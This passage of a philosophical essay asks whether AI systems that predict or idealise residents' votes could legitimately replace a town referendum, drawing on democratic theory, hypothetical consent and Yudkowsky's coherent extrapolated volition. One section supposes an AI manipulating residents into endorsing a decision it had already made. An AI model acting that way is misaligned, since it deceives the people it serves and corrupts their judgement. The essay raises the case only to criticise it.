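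A perfect predictor has the same limitation. Its forecast depends on what residents think. If 201 of the 5,200 residents who would vote to close Hill changed their minds, it would forecast 5,001 votes to 4,999 for closing River. But no one is obliged to act on its forecast. Philosophers who value democracy for more than its results disagree about whether this matters, because they disagree about what equal citizens owe one another.

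### Equality that residents can see

Thomas Christiano starts from the idea that a society should advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what this requires, and their own interests bias their judgement. He therefore argues that citizens must be able to see that society treats them as equals, even when they think a particular law is mistaken. An equal vote achieves this, because anyone can understand that each ballot counts once. If a wise minority decided instead, everyone else could see that society ranked their judgement lower.

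A perfect predictor of the referendum gives every resident's view the same weight. If everyone knows that the predictor is always right, they also know that their views count equally, which seems to meet Christiano's demand for visible equality. If residents don't know that it is always right, even an accurate predictor could fail the demand. They couldn't tell whether it had weighted their views equally, whereas in the referendum they could at least watch the clerks open the ballot boxes.

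Christiano could still object that he defends an equal *say*, and that a resident hasn't had a say just because their opinion goes into someone else's calculation. Making the calculation fully visible would not answer this objection, which is about who has power over the decision.

### Having no master

Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, rejects several familiar defences of democracy: that it gives people what they want, that it makes them self-governing, and that it offers them valuable civic activities. In his view, democracy matters because it helps people live together as social equals, with nobody above or below anyone else. Accuracy therefore does not justify using an AI system's predictions in place of votes, but Kolodny's view does not clearly count against doing so either.

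Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, explain that Kolodny distinguishes procedures that give everyone some input from procedures that are "merely equal". A lottery for military service is merely equal because everyone equally lacks influence over it. Kolodny also sees an advantage in inherited laws, since the dead can't be anyone's social superiors. An AI predictor could be acceptable for the same reason if no person has more power over it than anyone else.

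Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* uses equality to explain why people might have a duty to obey the law. Most theorists think a state can have authority over some people on some issues, for example because it has expertise or coordinates what they do. But no existing state has authority over all its subjects on every issue, so some laws don't morally bind everyone they apply to. If the democratic origin of a law can itself create a duty to obey, democracies have fewer of these "authority gaps".

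Viehoff's reasoning is roughly that someone who defies a fair vote claims more power over a shared decision than her neighbours have. If parents occupied Hill School to keep it open after a fair vote to close it, they would be overriding everyone else. They would arguably do the same if they defied a correct forecast, so the reasoning might also support a duty to comply with the predictor. But this works only if the people who run the predictor don't have more power than the parents.

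Philip Pettit's theory is less favourable to the predictor. He holds that a person is unfree, or *dominated*, when she depends on someone else's uncontrolled will, even if that person never interferes with her, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. As Sparks and Jayaram summarise his view, laws avoid domination only if citizens have equal and individualised control over how the state makes them. That includes equal votes in competitive elections and a way for individuals and groups to contest decisions. Officials must also rely on reasons that all citizens can accept. Pettit doesn't require citizens to deliberate on every decision.

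A resident's opinions affect the forecast, but she can't use the forecast to do anything. If the council follows it only because it chooses to, she depends on the council much as the town depended on its obliging mayor. Under Pettit's theory, this arrangement is therefore unacceptable even if every forecast is right. A predictor might be acceptable if the law required the council to follow it, residents could contest its use, and its operators were equally accountable to all residents.

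In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares the two ideals and notes that Kolodny's also entails a kind of freedom, "having no other individual as master". For both philosophers, then, whether the predictor could legitimately stand in for voting depends less on its accuracy than on which people would have power over the rest.

### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali assess LLMs against a longer list of six values. They consider the first three valuable in themselves and the other three valuable for what they bring about. The last column of the table shows how each value applies to a perfect predictor of the school referendum.

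| Value | What it asks for | With a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Every citizen has a right to contribute equally to a process that controls political power | Every view has equal weight, but nobody contributes |
| Authorisation | Citizens authorise those who govern and hold them to account | Residents can hold the council to account only for using the forecast |
| Participation | People can exercise civic virtue by taking part in politics | Residents lose this opportunity |
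| Conciliation | Losers have a clear reason to accept defeat, and opponents look for compromises | Losers know they would have lost, but nobody has to bargain with them |
| Transformation | People change their political views through dealing with one another | The predictor allows for these changes, but they don't take place |
| Collective intelligence | Decisions draw on what many people know | The decision is as good as the vote's, but residents may learn less |

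Lazar and Manuali say that these values matter far more when a state uses force than when people choose rules for a chatbot. A school closure is a small but coercive decision.

They assess AI proxies on the assumption that the technology works well. In favour of proxies, they note that politicians often represent their voters badly. They think the experiment is worth running, since faithful proxies and a fair rule for combining their votes might offer some of the benefits of participatory democracy for no more effort than citizens make now.

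Lazar and Manuali first object that people don't develop civic virtue by having software participate in politics for them. Proxies trained on a single survey also treat people's preferences as fixed. Regular updates could correct this, but people still wouldn't have the experience of changing their minds through dealing with someone who disagrees. Lazar and Manuali value that experience both in itself and for the better views it may produce.

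Lazar and Manuali also doubt that the losing side would have reason to accept the result, because nobody can inspect how an LLM gets from thousands of opinions to a verdict, whereas anyone can follow a majority vote. This is a good objection to a model that picks the winning policy itself. It applies less well to 10,000 proxies whose votes a clerk counts by majority rule, since the rule is as clear as in a referendum and each resident can check her own proxy's vote. She would have to ask her neighbours whether their proxies voted as they themselves would have.

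Lazar and Manuali conclude that AI political representatives seem "a bad idea" on first principles, though they allow that there may be more to say. They mention the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's more modest suggestion that AI could identify which comments in a public consultation are new, detailed or otherwise relevant. This would help officials find a parent's unusual argument about Hill School, and people would still make the decision.

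### Participation and comprehension

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, makes two of these concerns into conditions of legitimacy. He uses "algocracy" for any system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. This is broader than rule by Lechterman's algocrat, since officials may still review or carry out the decisions. His argument has three steps:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
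2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models his argument on Estlund's argument against giving power to whoever knows best. He thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and outcomes, so good results alone can't make an algorithm's decisions legitimate.

Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse in which software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the software. He fears that public decisions could go the same way, gradually moving from systems that people can easily follow to ones that nobody can. He thinks citizens don't need to understand every detail, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, not just know that it usually gets good results. Trade secrecy, machine-learning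 models that are hard to explain, and layers of software written by different teams all make this difficult.

The participation requirement in Danaher's first premise rules out the perfect predictor. The comprehension requirement is less of a problem for it. Everyone can understand the reason for closing Hill, which is that most residents would vote to close it, even if few can follow how the program predicts this. A referendum also doesn't reveal why 5,200 people voted as they did. A justifier that closed Hill for reasons no resident could follow would be a much clearer case of what Danaher fears.

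*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) challenges the link between opacity and illegitimacy. It argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to violations of people's rights and of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to be bound by those duties in the relevant way. That may be true of the software, but the council that buys it still has those duties. If a parent asks why Hill is closing and a councillor replies that nobody can explain the program, the councillor has failed in their duty to the parent.

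Danaher treats the loss of participation and comprehension as a serious drawback to weigh against the benefits of these systems, and he doesn't conclude that governments should dismantle them. They can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies would miss, and they might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, though designers' biases can also affect the systems. He doubts that any single remedy, such as human review, would remove the drawback.

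### How much control voters have now

Defenders of stand-ins can reply that these theories compare the predictor with a democracy that doesn't exist. Most citizens do little more than vote occasionally. Lechterman describes reformers' complaint that voting is infrequent and gives officials little information. Lazar and Manuali themselves think most voters don't want to spend hours deliberating. If 6,000 of the town's 10,000 voters stayed at home for the last referendum, a predictor that counted everyone's views would give those 6,000 people more weight than the referendum did.

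People who don't vote still have the opportunity to. Someone who has ignored local politics for 20 years can still turn up when the council wants to close her child's school, and officials know this. *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits* (Blog of the APA, 2020) describes the ideal as "fair opportunities for informed influence", which people can have without using them. Wodak's *What Is the Point of Political Equality?* argues that equal opportunity for influence should not be the orthodox account of political equality, so critics of AI stand-ins can't take that account for granted. But even a theory that doesn't require exactly equal opportunities can give grounds for objecting when everyone loses theirs.

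A second reply is that it seems odd to regret losing the influence of one vote, because one vote almost never decides anything. If each of 10,000 other residents independently has a 52% chance of voting to close Hill, the probability of an exact tie, which one more vote would break, is about 1 in 380,000.

Each of the town's 10,000 residents loses very little power by losing a vote. But together they lose the town's power to decide, and if the council gains that power, it has almost complete control over the result. Kolodny's and Pettit's theories require that nobody else have more power over the result, not that each person's vote be decisive. The reply that each resident loses very little therefore succeeds only if the power the residents lose doesn't pass to anyone.

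The third reply is that elected representatives already stand in for voters. Representatives decide most questions without consulting voters, and a good predictor might follow residents' views more closely. Some theorists of equality see this as a difficulty. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) accepts that equality favours elected governments over oligarchies and hereditary monarchies, but finds that the wide discretion officials have between elections is hard to justify. In *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, Bistagnino (2025) reports Kolodny's view that representation can avoid making citizens inferior if they keep enough control over decisions, but questions whether his model captures how representatives and citizens interact.

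This comparison shows that citizens can be equals without voting on everything, so the lack of a school referendum can't by itself make the closure illegitimate. But residents can vote out a councillor who closes the wrong school, and the prospect of losing may restrain her beforehand. Residents would need similar power over the predictor. They might have it if the elected council chose the system, answered for its results and could stop using it. The predictor would then be an instrument of representative government and share its existing weaknesses.

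### The people behind the machine

Lechterman raises a harder problem for the theory of social equality. An AI ruler would not live among people, expect deference or enjoy the privileges that usually come with power, so it isn't clear that its subjects would have a superior, as a dictator's subjects do.

Sparks and Jayaram develop this idea for law enforcement. They argue that today's automated systems have no will or intentions, and on Pettit's account only an agent that can intentionally interfere with people can dominate them. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has power over the people she stops, even if she is fair. If software applied the rules instead, nobody's treatment would depend on the officer's mood or on showing her enough respect. Sparks and Jayaram set aside the possibility of advanced AI with something like a will of its own.

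Their argument is about applying existing laws, and it doesn't transfer neatly to choosing which school to close. If the council would otherwise have chosen, a predictor could reduce the councillors' discretion. But if the residents would have decided by referendum, the councillors had no discretion to reduce, and the predictor can only add to the people who have power over the result.

Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that software merely carries out the will of whoever designed or installed it. They reply that even if this is true, general rules fixed in advance are better than an official's case-by-case decisions, because people know where they stand and don't have to curry favour. For the software to be more than a tool of its owners, they say, the people's representatives, or someone they authorise, must put it in place. Citizens must also be able to contest its decisions, which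 must be based only on factors that everyone can accept. A private bank's loan algorithm would not meet these conditions if customers had no influence over the bankers, no way to appeal and no reason to accept the criteria.

The school predictor could give extra influence to the people who train it, own it or can alter it. The trainers choose which vote it forecasts and whose views it includes. If the town has publicly fixed both, the trainers can't favour one side without making the forecast wrong. The owner can raise the price, decline to answer a question or withdraw the service just before a decision. Anyone who can change the software could move 201 votes from one side to the other.

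If an AI system predicted residents' votes perfectly, nobody would be altering them. On Pettit's account this isn't enough for freedom, because people with a kind master who never interferes are still unfree. If a company could change the forecast without anyone being able to stop it, residents would be relying on the company's good behaviour. Pettit's test for this freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A council fails this test if it avoids criticising its supplier for fear that the supplier will alter a forecast.

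Sætra's *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy* lists a shift of political power to private corporations among the recurring criticisms of AI. Danaher considers whether the real threat comes from the people who design these systems, and says this would not be reassuring, because rule by a technical elite has its own problems of legitimacy.

If instead nobody could alter the predictor and the law bound the council to follow it, no owner or councillor would have this power over the residents, and Kolodny's favourable view of inherited laws would seem to apply. The predictor would even be better than an old law in one respect, because its forecasts would change with residents' views and could cover a vote on abolishing the predictor itself.

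But somebody has to put that question to the predictor and act on the answer. A council that may refuse to ask can keep the predictor in place against the residents' wishes. Residents have real control if any fifty of them can demand the question and have a court enforce the answer, but that control comes from their ability to sign a petition and go to court. Predicting that they would do these things can't replace their doing them. So a predictor can satisfy Pettit's theory only as part of a system in which people still act for themselves.

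Some egalitarians would still object even if no human ruled. Sparks and Jayaram note that some republicans think rules can dominate people even when they don't express anyone's will, as in a caste system that assigns some people a lower status. If the town barred tenants from voting, a system that perfectly predicted the referendum result would exclude them too.

### What a losing voter could complain of

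Suppose Inés has two children at Hill School and would have voted to close River. The council closes Hill on the basis of a correct forecast that a referendum would have favoured closing it by 5,200 votes to 4,800. She can't complain that a referendum would have saved the school, or that her view counted for less than her neighbours' in the forecast. She also can't say that a speech at the town hall would have changed the result, because the forecast already included its effect.

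She can complain that nobody had to listen to her. In a campaign, the other side would have had to answer her arguments or risk losing votes, even if she had no chance of winning. The council could partly address this complaint with a public hearing, though people who can't affect a decision often get less attention.

Inés can also reject the claim that her neighbours outvoted her, because they didn't vote. The council decided to close Hill, relying on a prediction of how they would have voted. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that being able to blame those who exercise power over us may matter for equality, though they aren't sure that it is essential. If Inés asks the man next door why he voted against her children's school, he can truthfully say that he didn't, so she can blame only the council and those who ran the predictor.

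Her strongest complaint is about power. If the council was free to ignore the forecast, or the company could have altered it, they had a control over her children's school that they would not have had under a binding referendum, even though they used it exactly as the voters would have wished. The families who wanted Hill closed could make the same complaint, so it isn't just a complaint about losing. The council owes them all a referendum, or at least the right to demand one, although everyone knows that it would close Hill.

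If residents already have that right, and the law controls both the council and the company, little of this complaint remains. Inés might still feel that the closure was not the town's own doing. Lechterman reports that some philosophers take this seriously, because people may feel alienated from a social world that doesn't come from their own agency, even when it serves their interests. He finds it unclear how much this matters, and thinks many people might give up that agency in return for much less injustice. Kolodny denies that self-government justifies democracy, so he could not use it to support Inés.

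## Hypothetical agreement and idealised deliberation

The council could also defend closing Hill School by telling Inés that she would have supported the closure if she had spent several weekends in a citizens' assembly, hearing from the engineer, the bus company and the River School parents. If this is true, the closure matches the view she would hold after careful thought, so she can't simply call it something her neighbours want and she doesn't. But she has never held that view, and she hasn't agreed to anything.

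### A contract nobody made

The best-known argument of this kind is Rawls's *original position*, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions, so nobody can tailor them to their own advantage. In the same way, residents who didn't know where they lived might agree to close whichever school would leave pupils with the shorter bus rides. If that school is Hill, the council could tell Inés that she would have accepted the rule that closes it.

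Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". When people sign a real contract, their signature is itself a reason to hold them to it, even if they misjudged their interests. An agreement they would have made but didn't make gives no such reason.

Dworkin imagines two poker players who find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is one card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because she knows she is about to win. She would certainly have agreed to abandon such hands if asked before the game, but Dworkin thinks this hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the real argument, which is that abandoning the hand is fair and sensible. Likewise, if Inés would have changed her mind because Hill's roof is beyond repair, the council should tell her about the roof.

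In Dworkin's second example, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would have sold it for 100 dollars. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court can't fairly force him to sell it for that price on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have accepted on Monday.

Dworkin does accept hypothetical consent in one case. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion. The man's hypothetical consent helps to justify the transfusion, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids it. The treatment was in line with his will at the time, so he lost nothing when the doctor went ahead without asking.

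A forecast of today's referendum resembles the transfusion, because it concerns what residents want now. But the council can ask the residents, whereas the doctor couldn't ask his patient. The claim about Inés is closer to the painting, since it concerns what she would want in circumstances she isn't in. But the owner would have sold the painting out of ignorance, while Inés would support the closure because she had learned more. It seems less unfair to hold people to a choice they would make with better information. Dworkin's first point still applies, though, because what she would have learned may justify the closure, but her imaginary agreement doesn't add to that justification.

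### What hypothetical consent can justify

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts that hypothetical consent can't create obligations or permit anyone to use force. If a stranger weeds her garden and then demands 25 dollars because she would have agreed to pay that much, he has no right to the money. But she thinks that if ideal agents in ideal circumstances would choose a political principle, that makes the principle legitimate. Its legitimacy doesn't settle whether citizens must obey it or whether the state may enforce it. An American can regard the government of Canada as legitimate, for example, without having any duty to obey most of its laws.

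This defence is not enough for the council, which has to show that it may impose the closure on families who object. Stark uses "legitimate" to mean "justified", and she denies that justification alone permits coercion. She is also discussing abstract principles, which many different laws could implement. Hypothetical consent might support the principle that the town should spare its children long journeys without settling who may apply that principle to Hill and River.

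Stark also answers the charge that hypothetical consent is only a figure of speech. The charge would be true if ideal agents chose certain principles because those principles were already just. She prefers the view that the principles are just because ideal agents would choose them, with the imagined choice representing a fair procedure. Which principles are just then depends on how someone describes the agents and their circumstances. If an AI system works out what such agents would choose, its designers write that description.

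Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends hypothetical consent by distinguishing two things people value as autonomy: *nonalienation*, which is having a life that fits one's own deep commitments, and *sovereignty*, which is having the final say. He argues that this distinction helps identify the cases in which objections to hypothetical consent fail. For example, if an unconscious patient's religion forbids blood transfusions, her doctor has a reason to withhold one even though she hasn't refused it, because giving her blood would violate a commitment she has built her life around.

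If Inés would support the closure after careful thought, the closure may fit her deeper commitments better than her own vote would. She might care most that no child in town spends two hours a day on a bus, and not have realised which closure would prevent it. That is a good answer to someone who feels alienated from the decision, but it doesn't give Inés sovereignty. Enoch writes in a later article that people live more autonomously the more control they have over their lives, and a correct prediction gives Inés no control. She used to share the final say over the schools with her neighbours.

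### Habermas on actual discourse

Jürgen Habermas had a different objection to Rawls's thought experiment. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he argued that people can justify a moral norm only by actually discussing it with one another, not by imagining the discussion alone. But in the original position, everyone lacks the same information and reasons the same way, so a single philosopher can work out what all of them would choose.

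Habermas had two main reasons for requiring real discussion. First, people easily misdescribe one another's interests, and the best protection is to let each person speak for herself. Others must also be able to question her account, since she may be wrong about her own interests. Second, he thought a valid norm expresses a common will, which people form by convincing one another and not by separately reaching the same conclusion.

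The first reason wouldn't apply to a perfect simulation, because an AI system that knew exactly what Inés would say in the assembly and how she would answer criticism wouldn't misdescribe her interests. The second reason would still apply, because the residents wouldn't have convinced one another of anything. Whether this matters depends on whether a common will has value apart from the conclusion people reach.

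Habermas's own test is also partly hypothetical. He held that a norm is valid if it meets, or could meet, with the approval of everyone affected, as participants in a discussion. No real discussion includes everyone affected, lasts as long as people need and excludes all pressure, so he too has to ask what would happen in a better one. But the council would be using an imagined discussion to avoid a real one, while Habermas can use his to criticise a real one's results. If the town's assembly had left out the parents of disabled pupils, for example, residents could argue that it would have decided differently with them, and demand another meeting.

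Rawls replied to Habermas in 1995 that the original position is only a device, and that citizens themselves must judge his arguments in public debate. In his account, the philosopher works out a result alone but then has to persuade everyone else, so Rawls doesn't support the council either.

### Deliberative polls and the people who weren't there

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think under better conditions. South Korea used this method for the Shin-Kori reactors. A random sample of the public actually deliberates, and the hypothetical step is to infer that everyone else would have changed their minds in the same proportions.

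Cristina Lafont objects to that step in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Participants begin as a fair sample of the public, which is why their views seem to carry authority. By the end, they have learned things the public hasn't, so their views may no longer resemble the public's. If the council adopts their recommendation anyway, it asks everyone else to defer blindly to people they didn't choose and can't hold to account.

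Suppose 100 residents start out divided like the town, with 52 for closing Hill and 48 for closing River. After deliberating, 40 are for closing Hill and 60 for closing River. Most of the other 9,900 residents still want Hill to close. A resident outside the group can't tell whether she would have joined the 60 or the 40, so she can't regard the majority's conclusion as the one she would have reached herself.

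A perfect predictor could tell her, and could also confirm that 60% of the whole town would favour closing River if everyone attended. That would remove the doubt about whether the sample represents the town, but the resident would still have to live under a decision whose reasons she hasn't considered. Lafont thinks citizens should be able to see the laws they obey as ones they can endorse on reflection, which requires them to do some of the reflecting themselves.

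This demand is hard to meet for every question. Residents already rely on councillors for the bus timetable and on engineers for the safety of bridges. Lafont wants citizens to be able to contest a decision and get an answer, but she doesn't ask everyone to study everything. She would use deliberative polls to start public debate, for example by showing that people change their minds once they hear a neglected argument. The town could publish the assembly's reasons and then hold the referendum. If the 60% figure is right but residents don't have time to catch up with the assembly, they may still vote to close the wrong school, and Lafont has to accept that risk.

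### The simulated oracle

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan describes a system he calls "government by simulated oracle", which would replace deliberation with statistics. Everyone may vote, but voters also give demographic information and take a short test of basic political knowledge. The government then estimates what a public with the same demographic make-up would have chosen if everyone had got full marks, and carries out that choice. The method draws on work by political scientists such as Scott Althaus, who compared real public opinion with estimates of informed opinion.

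The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect each person's choice, demographic details and test score.
2. Fit a model that predicts the choice from the details and the score, and allow the effect of knowledge to differ between groups.
3. Set everyone's score to the maximum, keep their other details the same, and calculate each person's new probability of choosing each option.
4. Add up the new probabilities.

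Here is a simplified version for the school vote, with two groups and two scores.

| Residents | Number | Want to close Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Renters with low scores | 2,000 | 40% |
| Renters with high scores | 2,000 | 30% |
| Homeowners with low scores | 4,000 | 70% |
| Homeowners with high scores | 2,000 | 50% |

The actual votes to close Hill total 800 + 600 + 2,800 + 1,000, or 5,200. To estimate the informed vote, the program applies the high-scoring renters' 30% support for closing Hill to all 4,000 renters, and the high-scoring homeowners' 50% to all 6,000 homeowners. This gives 1,200 + 3,000, or 4,200, of 10,000 votes for closing Hill, so River closes. Counting only the high scorers' votes would have given renters half the influence, although they are only 40% of the town. The adjustment prevents groups that score well from gaining power this way.

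The estimate assumes that knowledge causes the difference between high and low scorers. But perhaps the high scorers live near Hill School and follow news about it because they want to keep it open. If that explains the whole difference in both groups, teaching everyone the facts would change no votes, and an informed town would still close Hill. The survey would produce the same table either way. Adding residents' addresses to the model would help control for where they live, but not for causes nobody has measured. Somebody must also choose the test questions, and questions about roofs may identify different people as informed than questions about bus routes.

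Even if the estimate is exactly right, the low scorers can still complain that their opinions didn't count. In the table, the program uses only the high scorers' choices, so all 6,000 low scorers could switch sides without changing the result. They affect it only by being part of each group.

With a finer scale, their votes can even count against the option they vote for. Suppose one group has equal numbers of people at each score from 0 to 5, and the program fits a straight line to their choices and takes its value at 5. Extra votes for closing Hill from people who scored 0 tilt the line downwards and so lower its value at 5. Anyone who scored 0 or 1 would therefore help her own side by voting for the other one. Brennan rejects the idea that people have a right to equal political power, so he may not mind. But a defender who says that the oracle only reports what residents themselves would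 want has to explain why some of them would be better off lying to it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), concerns what a superintelligent AI should do if people ever learn to control one. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

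Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate the volition of all humanity. In his summary, this is what people would wish if they

- knew more;
- thought faster;
- were more the people they wished they were;
- had grown up farther together.

Under the third condition, if Fred wants to kill Steve but also wants to become a person who doesn't hate anyone, for example, the extrapolation follows the second wish. The fourth requires the AI to model people influencing one another, as they would in real life. The AI should then act only where the extrapolated wishes agree, and it should extrapolate and interpret wishes as people would want it to.

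The proposal considers how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's wishes don't agree, the AI should leave their options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes an AI that would protect people from extinction but let them choose their own pizza toppings. If the town remained divided over its schools after everyone had learned more, this AI would leave the choice to the town. The proposal would therefore replace fewer ordinary votes than its scale suggests.

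Yudkowsky defined *spread* as the degree to which a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and *muddle* as the degree to which they contradict one another. If humanity's volition has too much of either, the attempt to extrapolate it should fail visibly and safely. He also admitted that 80% of extrapolated humanity might be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thought programmers who determined the outcome would be taking over the world. Instead he considered a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it.

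Most importantly for legitimacy, he wrote that such a volition "has no moral authority", so people who disagreed with it would have no duty to change their minds. He hoped it would give humanity emergency help and time to grow up, after which people might vote directly. He also didn't think human politicians should use the idea. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

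### Agreements that are too expensive to reach

*Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies hypothetical agreement to more everyday conflicts. It proposes that an AI system act on the agreement that the people affected would reach if they were rational and negotiated under the right conditions. Working out that agreement takes a lot of time and effort, even for advanced AI, so the system would approximate it with heuristics that are easier to apply but less accurate.

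For example, an AI system that books the town's sports hall might follow a simple rule for ordinary requests, such as first come, first served. If a flood left two hundred people without shelter, people would no longer agree to this rule, and the system might simulate a negotiation between those who need shelter and the badminton club that had booked the hall.

The time and effort needed to reach agreement are a good reason to simulate it for small or urgent decisions. Residents don't want a town meeting about every booking, and the people sheltering from the flood can't wait for one. In those cases the system is in a position like the doctor's. The reason becomes weaker as a decision becomes more important and less urgent. In the school referendum, each resident would spend only half an hour on a decision that will affect the town for decades. Even if a simulation correctly predicts what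 residents would agree to, they haven't actually agreed to it, so Dworkin's objection applies whatever the simulation costs.

### Better decisions that belong to nobody

All these designs face a dilemma. The more an AI system idealises the people it models, the better the modelled decision may be, but the less reason the real people have to see it as their own. Yudkowsky's measure of *distance* helps to show when this becomes a problem. At a short distance, a person would readily agree with her extrapolated volition if someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would agree only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

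Suppose Inés thinks that closing Hill would put her children on the bus for an hour, when the ride would take 20 minutes. Correcting this mistake is a small idealisation, and it makes the decision more hers than her actual vote would be, since that vote rests on a false belief. Suppose instead that the system models an Inés who has studied school finance for five years. Her conclusion may be wiser, but the real Inés can't yet see why. In a third version, Inés no longer cares more about her own children than about other people's. This might make her a fairer judge, but the real Inés may not want to become that person.

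The loss is therefore greatest when idealisation changes what people value, and smallest when it corrects their beliefs about facts they already treat as important. Designers can't always separate the two, because learning facts can also change people's values. A resident may, for example, care more about the pupils at River after she meets them.

More idealisation doesn't always produce better decisions. In *Alignment*, Trott proposes telling a powerful AI to do what a chosen person "would have wanted" after careful thought, using that person's views from before the AI became superhuman. A reader's reply collects objections to such ideas. Richard Ngo argues that there is no standard way to scale up a human mind, so someone has to make arbitrary choices about what to improve. Another objection is that a person's mood on hearing an argument can determine which later arguments she trusts, so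 small accidents could lead the same person to different values. A reader of Arbital's account mentions the philosopher David Sobel's objection that a perfected adviser might find the real person's life so poor by comparison that he would recommend ending it.

Trott's time limit makes the AI ignore anything the person it serves comes to want later, which is meant to stop the AI from manipulating her. But the limit could also hold her to an outdated view, as with the owner of the painting.

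At the extreme of idealisation, the people in the model have little in common with the actual residents. If their decision is good, the town can defend it only on the grounds that it is good. An instrumentalist will accept that defence. But such a system works like a justifier, and the claim that the residents "would have agreed" no longer distinguishes it from any other wise ruler.

### Would people endorse the idealisation?

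Defenders can reply that people want someone to correct their mistakes, and that if residents endorse the method of idealisation, its results are theirs even when they find them surprising. Rawls gave a similar answer when he asked why anyone should care about an agreement nobody made. In the passage Dworkin quotes, Rawls says that people do accept the conditions built into the original position, or that philosophical reflection might persuade them to.

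In the stronger of two versions of this reply, residents have actually endorsed the method. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let an AI be programmed with the other's figure, but both might agree to let it work out the answer from the evidence. People who disagree about values might likewise agree on a method before they know its result. That would be real consent, given in advance, and it raises questions about what people can sign away.

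Hypothetical agreement may also not last once people see the result. In a thought experiment on Arbital, ancient Greeks build such a system, look at its output and are horrified that nobody in the future dies gloriously in battle. They will protect their prejudices if they can reject the output, but they might miss a fatal error in the program if they can't look at it.

In the weak version, nobody has endorsed the method, but everyone would. If this means that residents would endorse it as they are now, the council can ask them instead of predicting their answer. If it means that they would endorse it once idealised, the test is too easy, because methods that lead to different decisions can both pass it. For example, one programme might educate residents through lectures by economists, and another through long visits to both schools. The first group might decide to close Hill and the second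 to close River, and each may be sure that it had the right education, partly because of what that education taught it to value.

Yudkowsky tried to avoid this circularity. In his proposal, the extrapolation starts from a person's present idea of wisdom, moves to what she would count as wiser if she knew more, and continues from there. This rules out some strange results, because each version of her must approve of the next. But a hundred steps that each look reasonable can still lead somewhere that Inés as she is now would find incomprehensible. If she can object only after all hundred steps, by then she will no longer have the objection.

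### Judging the steps

*Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay by the AI researcher Abram Demski, offers an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition that concentrates on the steps themselves. He first defines *endorsement*. Alice endorses Bob's belief about a claim if

P_Alice(claim | P_Bob(claim) = p) = p.

If Alice learned that Bob gives the claim a probability of p, she would expect to give it the same probability. She can endorse his value judgements in a similar way. She might also endorse her own future opinions, but not all of them. For example, she shouldn't trust the opinions she would have when drunk, or rely on her memory a year from now of what she had for lunch yesterday.

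Demski argues that an AI shouldn't try to maximise endorsement, because it would probably find cases where people endorse things they shouldn't. He therefore separates endorsement from *legitimacy*, by which he means the ideal that people should endorse, including whatever makes reasoning good. People can be wrong about what is legitimate. In his proposal, developers teach an AI what legitimate reasoning looks like, the AI tries to reason legitimately at every step, and humans and the AI work together to improve its understanding of legitimacy.

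The focus on steps avoids a problem with simply predicting approval. An AI system that accepts whatever the residents will eventually conclude could close River, spend a year persuading everyone that this was right, and then count their approval as proof. Demski's AI would give no weight to a conclusion that people reached because it had manipulated them. His approach also handles the two education programmes better than a test of endorsement does, since one can ask whether either programme hid evidence or started from a predetermined conclusion.

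But even if both programmes were honest and used only good arguments, they might lead to different schools. Demski suspects that legitimacy is too complex for a simple theory, and he lists dozens of features that may contribute to it, including valid logic, credible assumptions, resistance to refutation, and the absence of an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. That last feature would at least stop the AI from claiming that the town would have agreed when honest deliberation could go either way. One commenter objects that people also disagree about which reasoning is legitimate, so different starting points could again lead to different results. Demski also warns that an AI that learned to avoid all but a few kinds of manipulation could still cause a catastrophe.

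Demski chose the word "legitimacy" to suggest both sound reasoning and rightful authority, but sound reasoning doesn't guarantee authority. The neighbouring town's council might choose better and still have no right to close Hill. The items on Demski's list that concern authority are the ones a simulation has most trouble supplying. For group decisions, they include whether people reached the conclusion by a democratic process, and whether many of the people concerned have had an opportunity to object and haven't done so. An AI system can check its own logic without consulting anyone, but predicting that Inés wouldn't use an opportunity to object doesn't give her one.

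## Authorising an AI proxy in advance

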